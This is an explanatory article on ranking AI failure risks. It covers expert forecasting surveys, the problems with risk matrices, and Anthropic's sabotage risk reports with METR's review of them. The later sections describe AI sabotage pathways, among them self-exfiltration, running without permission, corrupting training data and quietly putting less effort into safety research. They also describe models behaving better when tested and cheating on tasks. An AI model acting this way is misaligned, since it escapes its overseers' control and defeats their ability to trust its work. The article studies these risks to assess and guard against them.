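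A developer that cares mostly about preventing disasters should therefore rank failures by their chance of catastrophe, which changes the list. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, the category closest to scenario E, at about 17% under business as usual. That is higher than their figure for false information, even though false information made the top five and misalignment did not.

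With pragmatic mitigations, the figure for misalignment fell to 9% and the figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, as did weapons and cyberattacks. Environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and centralisation of power (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues say their data can't show whether the risks with the biggest drops in probability are the easiest to reduce, because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. Competitive dynamics is a partial exception. It started lower than dangerous capabilities, but its probability fell by more than half, so experts may think that races are easier to slow. They may also have had different policies in mind, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations to one sentence.

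### Severity and concern

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, ranked 8th in concern but 20th in severity.

Part of the difference may come from who answered each question. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 to rate environmental harm. But everyone could choose any risk as a top concern, including risks they had mostly read about in the news.

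The severity scale probably contributed too. Its ten kinds of harm don't include loneliness, dependence or loss of judgement, so an expert who feared these had to rate them as something like deaths or violations of rights. One expert who chose overreliance described a slow erosion of human judgement that becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. That worry is coherent, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the ten categories.

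For the invented developer, the choice of ranking matters most for scenario D, in which the model agrees with vulnerable users. D would rank near the bottom by severity but in the top third by concern.

### Wave 9 of the forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

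The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

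The panel also considered a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
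|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The increase in risk is more than twelvefold for 2030 and roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, though the Forecasting Research Institute summarises it as roughly fivefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one this large could happen.

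The panellists' forecasts about the pace of progress can't be used as weights to combine the two rows into one overall probability, as a commenter points out on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. The panellists predicted what percentage of them would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. Somebody who is almost certain that 30% will choose "slow" should answer 30%, which is the share of the vote they expect and can't serve as the probability of slow progress.

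The smallest estimates are the least reliable. Ezra Karger, who works on these surveys, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A panellist who writes 0.08% may not have a clear sense of how that differs from 0.8%.

### Why the two panels seem to disagree

Wave 9's answers imply a probability for the next few years. Multiplying the experts' 62% by the one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives

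$$0.62 \times 0.25 = 0.155$$

or roughly 15% for any such event from any cause. (This is only approximate, because panellists who think an event is likely may also expect it sooner.) The superforecasters' answers give 17.5%. But the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, with an earlier deadline of September 2030.

The two surveys' estimates look inconsistent. Both set the threshold for money at $100 billion, but the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. Any event that kills a million people also kills 50, so a forecaster can't coherently think a million deaths are more likely than 50. The Delphi experts also answered more than six months earlier, when AI systems were less capable, which makes their higher number more surprising.

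The surveys differ in several other ways, though, and some of these could explain the gap without any real disagreement about AI.

The most important difference is probably that Wave 9's question was about a single event, whereas the Delphi experts estimated how much harm a risk would cause over five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the Delphi threshold as "an event", but some experts didn't read it that way. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than $20 billion a year and treated this as catastrophic, presumably because five such years would exceed the $100 billion threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass the threshold without any single attack that would count in Wave 9.

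Much of that crime would have happened without AI. The Delphi question didn't tell experts whether to subtract this baseline, and one asked whether the harm should be absolute or relative to a world without AI. Another noticed that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as "catastrophic", even in a future where society was flourishing. By contrast, Wave 9 panellists would probably not call a gradual loss of jobs an event.

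Intangible harms widen the gap further. An expert who fears a surveillance state or the end of democracy can include those outcomes in the Delphi estimate for centralisation of power, but Wave 9's question covers only deaths and damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

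The 21.5% also applies only if nobody adds safeguards, whereas Wave 9's panellists had to allow for the chance that governments and companies would act. If a Delphi expert thought business as usual and pragmatic mitigations equally likely, the combined figure for dangerous capabilities would be about 17%, already close to Wave 9's 15%.

Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 60 and 90%. The median is 5%, but the two highest estimates raise the mean to nearly 22%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so their medians could be quite a bit lower than their means. They have published their data, so anyone could check. LEAP's experts also disagreed a lot, which its medians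 don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in its expert forecasts to differences between experts.

The choice of panellists can matter even more than the choice of average. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people debated the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. Worried experts put the risk at 20%, while sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

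The Delphi panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than other experts. LEAP draws on a wider group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in an earlier survey included 60 economists and 63 computer scientists. In Wave 9, superforecasters thought a 50-death event more likely than the experts did, so including more superforecasters would not always lower the estimates.

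Finally, "dangerous capabilities" combines several risks, since it covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. It also overlaps with several other categories. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics might lead companies to release unsafe systems, so most of the resulting harm would also belong in another category.

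Because of this overlap, it would be a mistake to add the risks together or combine them as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe ($1 - 0.9^{18}$). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

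All of these differences except the overlap tend to push the Delphi figures up, so the two panels' actual disagreement may be much smaller than the gap between their numbers. We can't tell how much each difference contributes. The best test would be to ask one panel both questions.

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with outside forecasts and find them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That standard is generous, since 21.5% would be consistent with about 2%. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. This is true if the 10% is a good estimate of a well-defined disaster. But they say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and an expert could reach 10% by adding up the harm from ordinary fraud.

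### What a developer can use

The rankings are most useful for finding gaps. In an afternoon, the invented developer's team can go through the 24 Delphi categories and check whether each one covers anything on its longer list of 43 entries. C fits under weapons and cyberattacks, D under overreliance and E under misalignment. The team should worry if it finds nothing under multi-agent risks, because the attack on Hugging Face depended on agents passing messages to one another.

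Competitive dynamics can cause a failure inside the company, such as managers cutting the last month of testing after a rival announces a similar agent. The Delphi experts gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, so the team shouldn't skip a category just because it sounds like a job for governments or someone else.

Wave 9's list of likely causes points to a more specific gap. The developer's agent writes code, but none of the six scenarios involves a customer running that code in a hospital or a water system. For example, the agent could introduce a subtle error, a tired engineer could approve it, and a water treatment plant could shut down, all without an attacker or a misaligned model. This scenario belongs on the longer list, and perhaps among the six.

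The panels won't find every gap. None of the 24 categories closely describes scenario B, in which the company forgets to connect a safeguard to a product. The nearest, governance failure, is mainly about regulation that can't keep up with AI. The team found B by looking at its own products and safeguards, which outside experts could not have done.

A developer can also use the rankings to check the order of its own list. If the team ranks criminal intrusions last when both panels rank cyberattacks near the top, it should explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a model that is poor at hacking, so the team shouldn't move a scenario up or down simply to match the panels.

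The panels can't supply a probability for the developer's own system. The Delphi figure of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks covers every AI system in the world over five years and concerns harms of at least $100 billion or something equally grave. The losses the team is trying to estimate are hundreds or thousands of times smaller. In Scenario C, each successful attack causes an illustrative loss of $300 million, which is only "severe" on the Delphi scale, and the break-in at an outside company causes an illustrative loss of $10 million, which is "substantial".

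The developer also can't estimate its own part of the risk by scaling the figure to its share of the world's AI users. Criminals look for a model that is capable and poorly guarded, whatever its popularity. If the developer had 2% of users, it could still account for almost none of the risk or almost all of it, depending on its own safeguards. Multiplying 21.0% by 0.02, which gives about 0.4%, would therefore not produce a reliable estimate.

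## Building a ranked matrix with stated confidence

Outside panels can't tell the invented developer how likely its own scenarios are, so the team has to rank A to F from its own estimates. Companies in many industries do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. People put each scenario in a cell, and the cell's colour or score decides how much attention the scenario gets. A matrix can put scenarios in the wrong order, though, and lists like this developer's are especially prone to that. The following procedure avoids most of the trouble:

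1. Choose one period and one unit of harm for every scenario.
2. Define the bands of likelihood and severity by numbers.
3. Estimate a central value and a range for each scenario's likelihood and loss.
4. Record how good the evidence is, on a separate scale.
5. Rank the scenarios using the numbers, not the colours.
6. Change the estimates within their ranges and see whether the order survives.

### Period, unit and bands

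The team uses the first year after release as its period and dollars as its unit. It counts harm to anyone, because much of the damage would fall on outsiders. The loss for a scenario is the total for the year if the scenario happens at least once, so a missing filter that harms five users instead of one raises the loss but not the likelihood.

When there is too little data for exact probabilities, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. The team's likelihood bands are 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, and its loss bands are $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million and so on. Bands of equal width would be impractical for losses that run from thousands of dollars to billions. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that covering 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 takes 1,000 levels, while a logarithmic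 scale needs about four.

There should also be no gaps between the bands. On the severity scale that MIT FutureTech gave its Delphi panel, "severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion. A $50 billion loss, which scenario E could plausibly cause, therefore fits neither level.

### How a coloured grid reverses the order

The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known case against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Krisper retells one of his examples. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard, an analyst would arguably rate both leaks "frequent", the top level. The one-ounce leak is "negligible" in severity, so the grid makes it a medium risk. The ten-pound leak is "marginal" or "critical", which makes it a high risk. But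 the small leak comes to

$$1 \times 5 \times 24 \times 7 = 840 \text{ ounces} = 52.5 \text{ pounds a week},$$

more than five times as much as the leak that the grid ranks above it.

This happens because the top frequency band has no upper limit, so 840 leaks a week count the same as one. An engineer could fix this case by rating pounds per week instead of pounds per leak, but Cox proved that a careful choice of units and colours can't always solve the problem.

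Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof for non-specialists. Likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Cox sets three modest conditions. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't move a scenario from green to red without passing through yellow. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

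Even this grid ranks some pairs of scenarios in the wrong order. Suppose each axis is divided into equal thirds. A scenario with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 1 is green, with a risk of 0.32. A scenario with 0.34 for both is yellow, with a risk of about 0.12. The green scenario's risk is nearly three times as large. No colouring can prevent this, because scenarios with the same risk $n$ lie on the curve $xy = n$, which the grid's straight lines can't follow.

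The permitted colouring is also useless for the invented developer, because all six of its scenarios would be green on a grid with equal thirds and losses up to $1 billion. Scenarios C, E and F are in the bottom third for likelihood, so they would be green however much harm they caused.

Tenfold bands are much better. With likelihood $p$ and loss $x$,

$$\log_{10}(px) = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} x,$$

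so on a logarithmic grid the curves of equal risk become straight diagonals. But the cells are still wide. Take the cell for 1% to 10% and $100 million to $1 billion, which holds scenarios C and F. Expected loss in that cell can be anything from $1 million to $100 million. Moving down one loss band changes this to $0.1 million to $10 million, so a scenario in the lower cell can have ten times the expected loss of one in the higher cell. If a scenario is two steps higher, the order can't be wrong. A team that insists on ranking by cell should therefore ignore differences of one step.

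A small change in likelihood can also move a scenario into a different band. Scenario E has an illustrative likelihood of 1%, exactly where two bands meet. Lowering it to 0.9% moves E down a whole band, although its expected loss drops only from $8 million to $7.2 million.

Many organisations introduce further error by numbering the bands and multiplying the numbers. Wolters Kluwer criticises safety guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority for apparently doing this, because it makes a "remote" and "hazardous" event look twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. The numbers give the order of the bands but not how far apart they are. If each step up a band multiplies the risk by ten, a team should add the numbers instead. Band pairs 5 and 1, 4 and 2, and 3 and 3 then all cover the same range of expected loss, but multiplying gives them scores of 5, 8 and 9.

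Engineers doing FMEA can make a similar mistake. They multiply a severity rank by ranks for other factors, including how easily someone would detect the failure. Krisper objects that good detection can greatly lower the resulting score without reducing the hazard.

Cox's most worrying point is that when likely failures do little harm and unlikely ones do a lot, ranking scenarios at random can be more accurate than using the matrix, as Eight to Late explains. The invented developer's scenarios follow this pattern. From most to least likely, they are B, A, D, C, F, E, and ranking them from most to least harmful exactly reverses that order.

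### Whether to keep the grid

People who use risk matrices don't find these criticisms decisive. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix promotes discussion, which is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". He adds that it brings some consistency, keeps a workshop on track and produces results quickly. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can get misleading ratings from one. Elsewhere, he replies to Cox and other critics that they study poorly defined matrices apart from the inputs people use.

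He is probably right about the discussion. An engineer who has to choose between "1% to 10%" and "10% to 100%" will explain her reasons, and a colleague can disagree with them. But he can't defend the ranking by blaming poorly defined matrices, because the problem with straight borders affects well-defined ones too. Badly made matrices also seem to be common. According to an article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers examined assigned colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

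Krisper would get rid of matrices altogether. In his preferred method, analysts estimate ranges, run a Monte Carlo simulation and draw a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount, as Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Managers compare this with a second curve for the losses they are willing to accept. The method removes the errors that come from bands, but Krisper concedes that it can't reveal a factor everyone forgot. Someone also still has to decide what losses are acceptable.

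Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) take a middle position for AI in *Risk Tiers*, a memo that came out of a meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They would keep a matrix as long as each category corresponds to numbers. For example, a developer might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance.

The invented developer should use the underlying numbers for the ranking and the grid as a picture. This takes almost no extra work, since the team has to estimate the numbers anyway to choose a cell.

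### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

The grid doesn't show how good the evidence is. US intelligence agencies and climate scientists have both tried to solve this problem by reporting likelihood and confidence separately.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, sets the rules for American intelligence analysts. It defines seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence concerns the basis for a judgement, including its logic, the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "We have low confidence that the group will probably attack" to mean that an attack is unlikely. Analysts may instead write "The group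 will probably attack. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have one source."

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a different scheme. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), lead authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and how far the evidence and the experts agree as low, medium or high. From these ratings they judge confidence on a five-point scale from very low to very high, which readers should not interpret as a probability. They must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding. Likelihood has its own scale, on which "very unlikely" means a probability of 0–10% and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%. Lead authors mustn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't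 know.

A developer should give each probability as a percentage and leave out verbal labels, which are a poor basis for comparing scenarios. Scenario B, at 40%, is "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Scenario F, at 2%, has "almost no chance" on the intelligence scale, which could mislead a manager because the scenario has the second-largest expected loss on the list.

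Confidence has also proved hard to keep separate from probability in practice. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019 but made public five years later, reports that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". It also questions whether the two ideas are fully separable, because the facts that support a probability also support confidence in it. In its examples about invented countries, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is plausible with moderate confidence, but "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" is nonsensical with low confidence, because such weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

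The IPCC has had similar trouble. *Confident, likely, or both*, which analyzes three later IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

The Sylvania example raises an awkward question about scenario E. If low confidence rules out a probability near 100%, shouldn't it also rule out one near 0%, such as 1%? I don't think it does in general, 

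because any detailed story about the future starts out improbable, and it takes evidence to make it likely. But the team should check that weak evidence hasn't produced a number that is too comfortable. If E's likelihood could really be as high as 10%, and the team gives that possibility one chance in five, the overall likelihood is at least 2%.

The IPCC would mostly leave the number out. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. That suits the IPCC, whose readers want to know what scientists have established, but a safety team's managers would probably treat a blank next to scenario E as a zero. For a safety team, Kaplan and Garrick's advice to give a number even when data is scarce is better, provided the confidence appears beside it.

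Team members can also follow the IPCC's advice to estimate individually before discussing their estimates, as in the IDEA protocol, and to judge two findings separately when one depends on the other. For scenario E, the team would rate its evidence about the model's aims separately from its evidence about whether staff would notice a ruined experiment.

For the invented developer, these criteria would be enough:

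- High confidence means that counted cases from the same system, or a very similar one, support both the likelihood and the loss, and that people estimating alone gave central figures within a factor of two.
- Moderate confidence means that real cases or tests cover the main steps, at least roughly, and the separate estimates are within a factor of ten.
- Low confidence means that an essential step has no cases or tests behind it, or that the separate estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

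To stop everyone choosing "moderate", the team requires a written reason that names the evidence. A row without one gets "low".

### The six scenarios in numbers

All the figures and evidence in this table are illustrative. Each entry gives a central estimate, followed in brackets by the lowest and highest values the team would defend. The central figures for C come from the team's earlier calculation. C's range of losses is now higher because the team also allows for thefts from a supplier that holds several companies' records.

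| Scenario | Likelihood in the first year | Loss if it occurs | Expected loss | Upper ends multiplied | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A test reaches the internet | 30% (10–50%) | $5M ($1M–$50M) | $1.5M | $25M | Moderate: the contractor's records show past setup errors, and other developers have had similar break-ins |
| **B.** A safeguard is missing from one product | 40% (20–60%) | $2M ($0.2M–$20M) | $0.8M | $12M | Moderate: the team has found such gaps before, and past complaints give a rough idea of the harm |
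| **C.** Criminals use the model in an intrusion | 5% (1–15%) | $300M ($100M–$3B) | $15M | $450M | Moderate: crime records and test scores cover the main steps, though the evidence on the final theft is weak |
| **D.** The model validates harmful beliefs | 25% (10–45%) | $20M ($2M–$200M) | $5M | $90M | Low: tests can measure agreeable answers, but nobody has counted how often users act on them |
| **E.** The model undermines safety research | 1% (0.05–10%) | $800M ($50M–$100B) | $8M | $10B | Low: the team has no evidence for the first step, and its separate estimates differ by more than a factor of ten |
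| **F.** Thieves take the weights | 2% (1–10%) | $500M ($50M–$10B) | $10M | $1B | Low: the company has logs of attempted intrusions, but no cases that show what thieves would do with the weights |

None of the six failures on this list is rated high confidence. The failure with the best evidence, the deletion of customer files, went to the product engineers before the team made the list.

B is the most likely at 40%, followed by A and D. This order is useful for deciding which problems staff should expect to deal with in an ordinary year. C has the highest expected loss at $15 million, followed by F, E, D and A, with B last. E has the highest expected loss if the upper ends of both the likelihood and loss ranges are used, at $10 billion, ten times as much as F.

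Multiplying the lower ends of the ranges gives $1 million for C, $500,000 for F, $200,000 for D, $100,000 for A, $40,000 for B and $25,000 for E. E could therefore be the worst scenario on the list or the least important, depending on which end of its ranges is closer to the truth. The other five stay in the same order at the upper ends, except that F overtakes C.

### What the upper ends mean

Multiplying the upper ends is a crude stress test. It shows the result if the team was too optimistic about both numbers, but not how likely that is. Suppose each upper end is a 95th percentile, so the team gives a 5% chance to anything higher. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both numbers exceed their upper ends is only 0.25% ($0.05^2$).

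To get a 95th percentile for the product, the team needs to assume a shape for its uncertainty. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose the brackets for E are 90% ranges of this kind. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 0.7% and $2.2 billion, which multiply to $16 million. The likelihood could be out by a factor of $10^{1.15}$ in either direction and the loss by a factor of $10^{1.65}$. Independent errors partly cancel, so the factor for the product is

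$$10^{\sqrt{1.15^2 + 1.65^2}} \approx 10^{2.01} \approx 103$$

and the 95th percentile is about $1.6 billion rather than $10 billion. It would reach $10 billion only if the two errors always went together. They might do so to some extent, because a model that is better at hiding sabotage would probably succeed more often and do more damage each time.

The ranges also cast doubt on E's expected loss. Multiplying two central estimates gives a true expected loss only if both are averages and they are independent. But if the team gives a 1% chance to a loss of $100 billion when E occurs, that possibility alone adds $1 billion to the average loss, which is more than the central estimate of $800 million. That estimate can be an average only if the chance of such a loss is below 0.8%, and nobody on the team has evidence that precise. The $8 million is best read as a central guess that could be far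 too low.

### When to report a tie

A simple way to test a ranking is to check how far one number must move before two scenarios swap places. F overtakes C if its likelihood rises from 2% to just over 3%, and E does so at about 1.9%. Both changes are well within the brackets, so the order of these three scenarios means very little.

D ties with C if D's loss rises from $20 million to $60 million. This could happen without any new facts, because part of D's loss is injury to users, and someone had to choose a dollar value for each injury. If injuries make up nearly all the loss, tripling that value is enough. The team should record the value where readers can find it and object to it.

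The team can run a simulation to estimate how often the order would change when all the numbers vary together, rather than one at a time. Each run draws a likelihood and a loss for every scenario and records which has the larger product. The results below treat all the brackets as independent 90% lognormal ranges, as for E above.

| How often the row has the larger expected loss | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
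| **C** | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| **F** | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| **E** | 66% | 77% | 84% |

C ranks above F in 49% of draws and above E in 54%, so this evidence gives little basis for calling C the top risk.

The team should choose a threshold before it looks at the results. Suppose it agrees to rank one scenario above another only when the first is ahead in at least 75% of draws. C and F then rank above D, A and B, and are tied with each other. D ranks above B, but A is tied with both D (69%) and B (67%), so the team may as well report D, A and B as one group and mention that D is probably ahead of B.

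E doesn't fit in either group because it ranks above A and B often enough, but not above D. The team puts it in the top group because its upper end is much worse than any of the others', and notes this reason next to the entry. The team reports C, E and F as the top group, followed by A, B and D, and lists the letters alphabetically within each group so that readers don't infer a ranking from their order.

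These percentages depend on the assumed shape and on the draws being independent, but some errors would affect two scenarios at once. If the team has underestimated how many capable criminals are interested in its model, C and F are both too low, and correcting this might leave their order unchanged. Shared errors like this make a ranking more stable than it is in the simulation. Correcting an error that affects only one scenario, such as a missing route to stealing the weights, could move that scenario's estimate outside its brackets.

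The team can't say with any confidence whether E has a likelihood of 0.05% or 10%, and a more precise simulation won't help much. Caputo and colleagues suggest that when error bars are unacceptably large, developers should define tiers by how much of a harmful scenario has come true. For E, the lowest tier might be a model weakening an experiment in a simulated laboratory. In the next tier, the model weakens a real experiment and a colleague catches the fault by repeating the work. In the highest, the company relies on the faulty result and releases an unsafe system. The team can check which of these events it has already seen without estimating E's likelihood.

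## How AI developers rank their own failure scenarios

Scenario E is the hardest of the six to place, and Anthropic has publicly tried to assess a very similar scenario. Its risk reports are the most detailed published example of an AI developer rating its own possible failures. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a written argument that Anthropic's policy would require once its models passed a certain level of ability. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

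They gave two general reasons, with moderate confidence. The model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and it probably couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think these reasons were enough, so they also examined each of the main pathways to harm.

### Four threats and eight pathways

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in February, the company assessed all its models together and rated four threats.

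| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to make new kinds of weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

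Anthropic assesses both the marginal and the absolute risk of each threat. The marginal risk is the danger its systems add to that from other developers' systems. The absolute risk is the danger the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that reported only its marginal risk could make itself look harmless. If five companies sell models that would help a criminal equally, taking one off the market changes very little, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero even though the five together create the whole problem.

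For sabotage, Anthropic lists eight pathways:

1. The model quietly puts less effort into safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants weaknesses in code that would help later misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
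7. It undermines research at other AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic judges a sabotage pathway by considering whether the model could carry out the sabotage, whether it has any tendency to try, and whether somebody would notice in time. The company considers serious sabotage very unlikely at one extreme, where models can't do complex technical work reliably and people check everything they produce. At the other extreme, where models do the work of senior engineers with very little oversight, it calls serious sabotage "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and on the monitoring.

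More capable models also tend to be harder to monitor, which makes estimates of how likely a failure is unstable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is capable of some sabotage, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 10% chance that nobody would notice. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of undetected sabotage. A better model might have a 50% chance of being capable and, because its work is harder to check, a 50% chance of going unnoticed. The chance of undetected sabotage is then 1 in 40, even though the chance that the model would try is still 10%.

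### What METR accepted and disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it agreed about five of the eight pathways. It mostly agreed about the other three (reduced effort on safety research, corrupted training data and government decisions) but found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning about them.

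Anthropic's case also rested on four claims that apply to every pathway: its training was unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, its tests had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests, and it couldn't reason secretly or plan well enough to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards. METR accepted three and marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't hide its goals.

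METR had two main objections. First, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and METR thought Anthropic hadn't investigated this enough. METR already knew of some mild misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, so it suspected there was more. Second, METR thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities, mainly a small survey of its own employees, who might easily miss a new ability.

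METR complained that Anthropic made few testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and never said roughly how much misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. Both omissions make the assessment hard to prove wrong. METR recommended deeper investigation of test awareness and disguised reasoning.

The review includes a good example of how to treat a mistake. Anthropic told METR that an experiment measuring how well the model could carry out covert side tasks had methodological faults, and that the model was probably less skilled at them than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried about undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

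METR says it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable, but a few weeks of use is weak evidence, as it would be for any new system.

METR was harsher about automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), by August Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

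### How Anthropic divided the risk in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The misalignment chapter concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE. This time Anthropic set out the argument almost as a calculation. Let $R$ be the catastrophic harm that the company should expect from misalignment after its safeguards have done their work. Anthropic splits it into three parts:

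$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The listed part covers harm through the eight pathways, and the unlisted part covers harm through any other pathway. Both concern unintended misalignment. The engineered part covers misalignment that a person or another AI system deliberately puts into the model.

Anthropic then divides the listed part by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, so that it affects the model across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in narrow conditions that testers might miss. For each type $i$, the risk has three factors:

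$$R_i = p_i \times h_i \times u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that this type of misalignment exists, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic gives these ratings.

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
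| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

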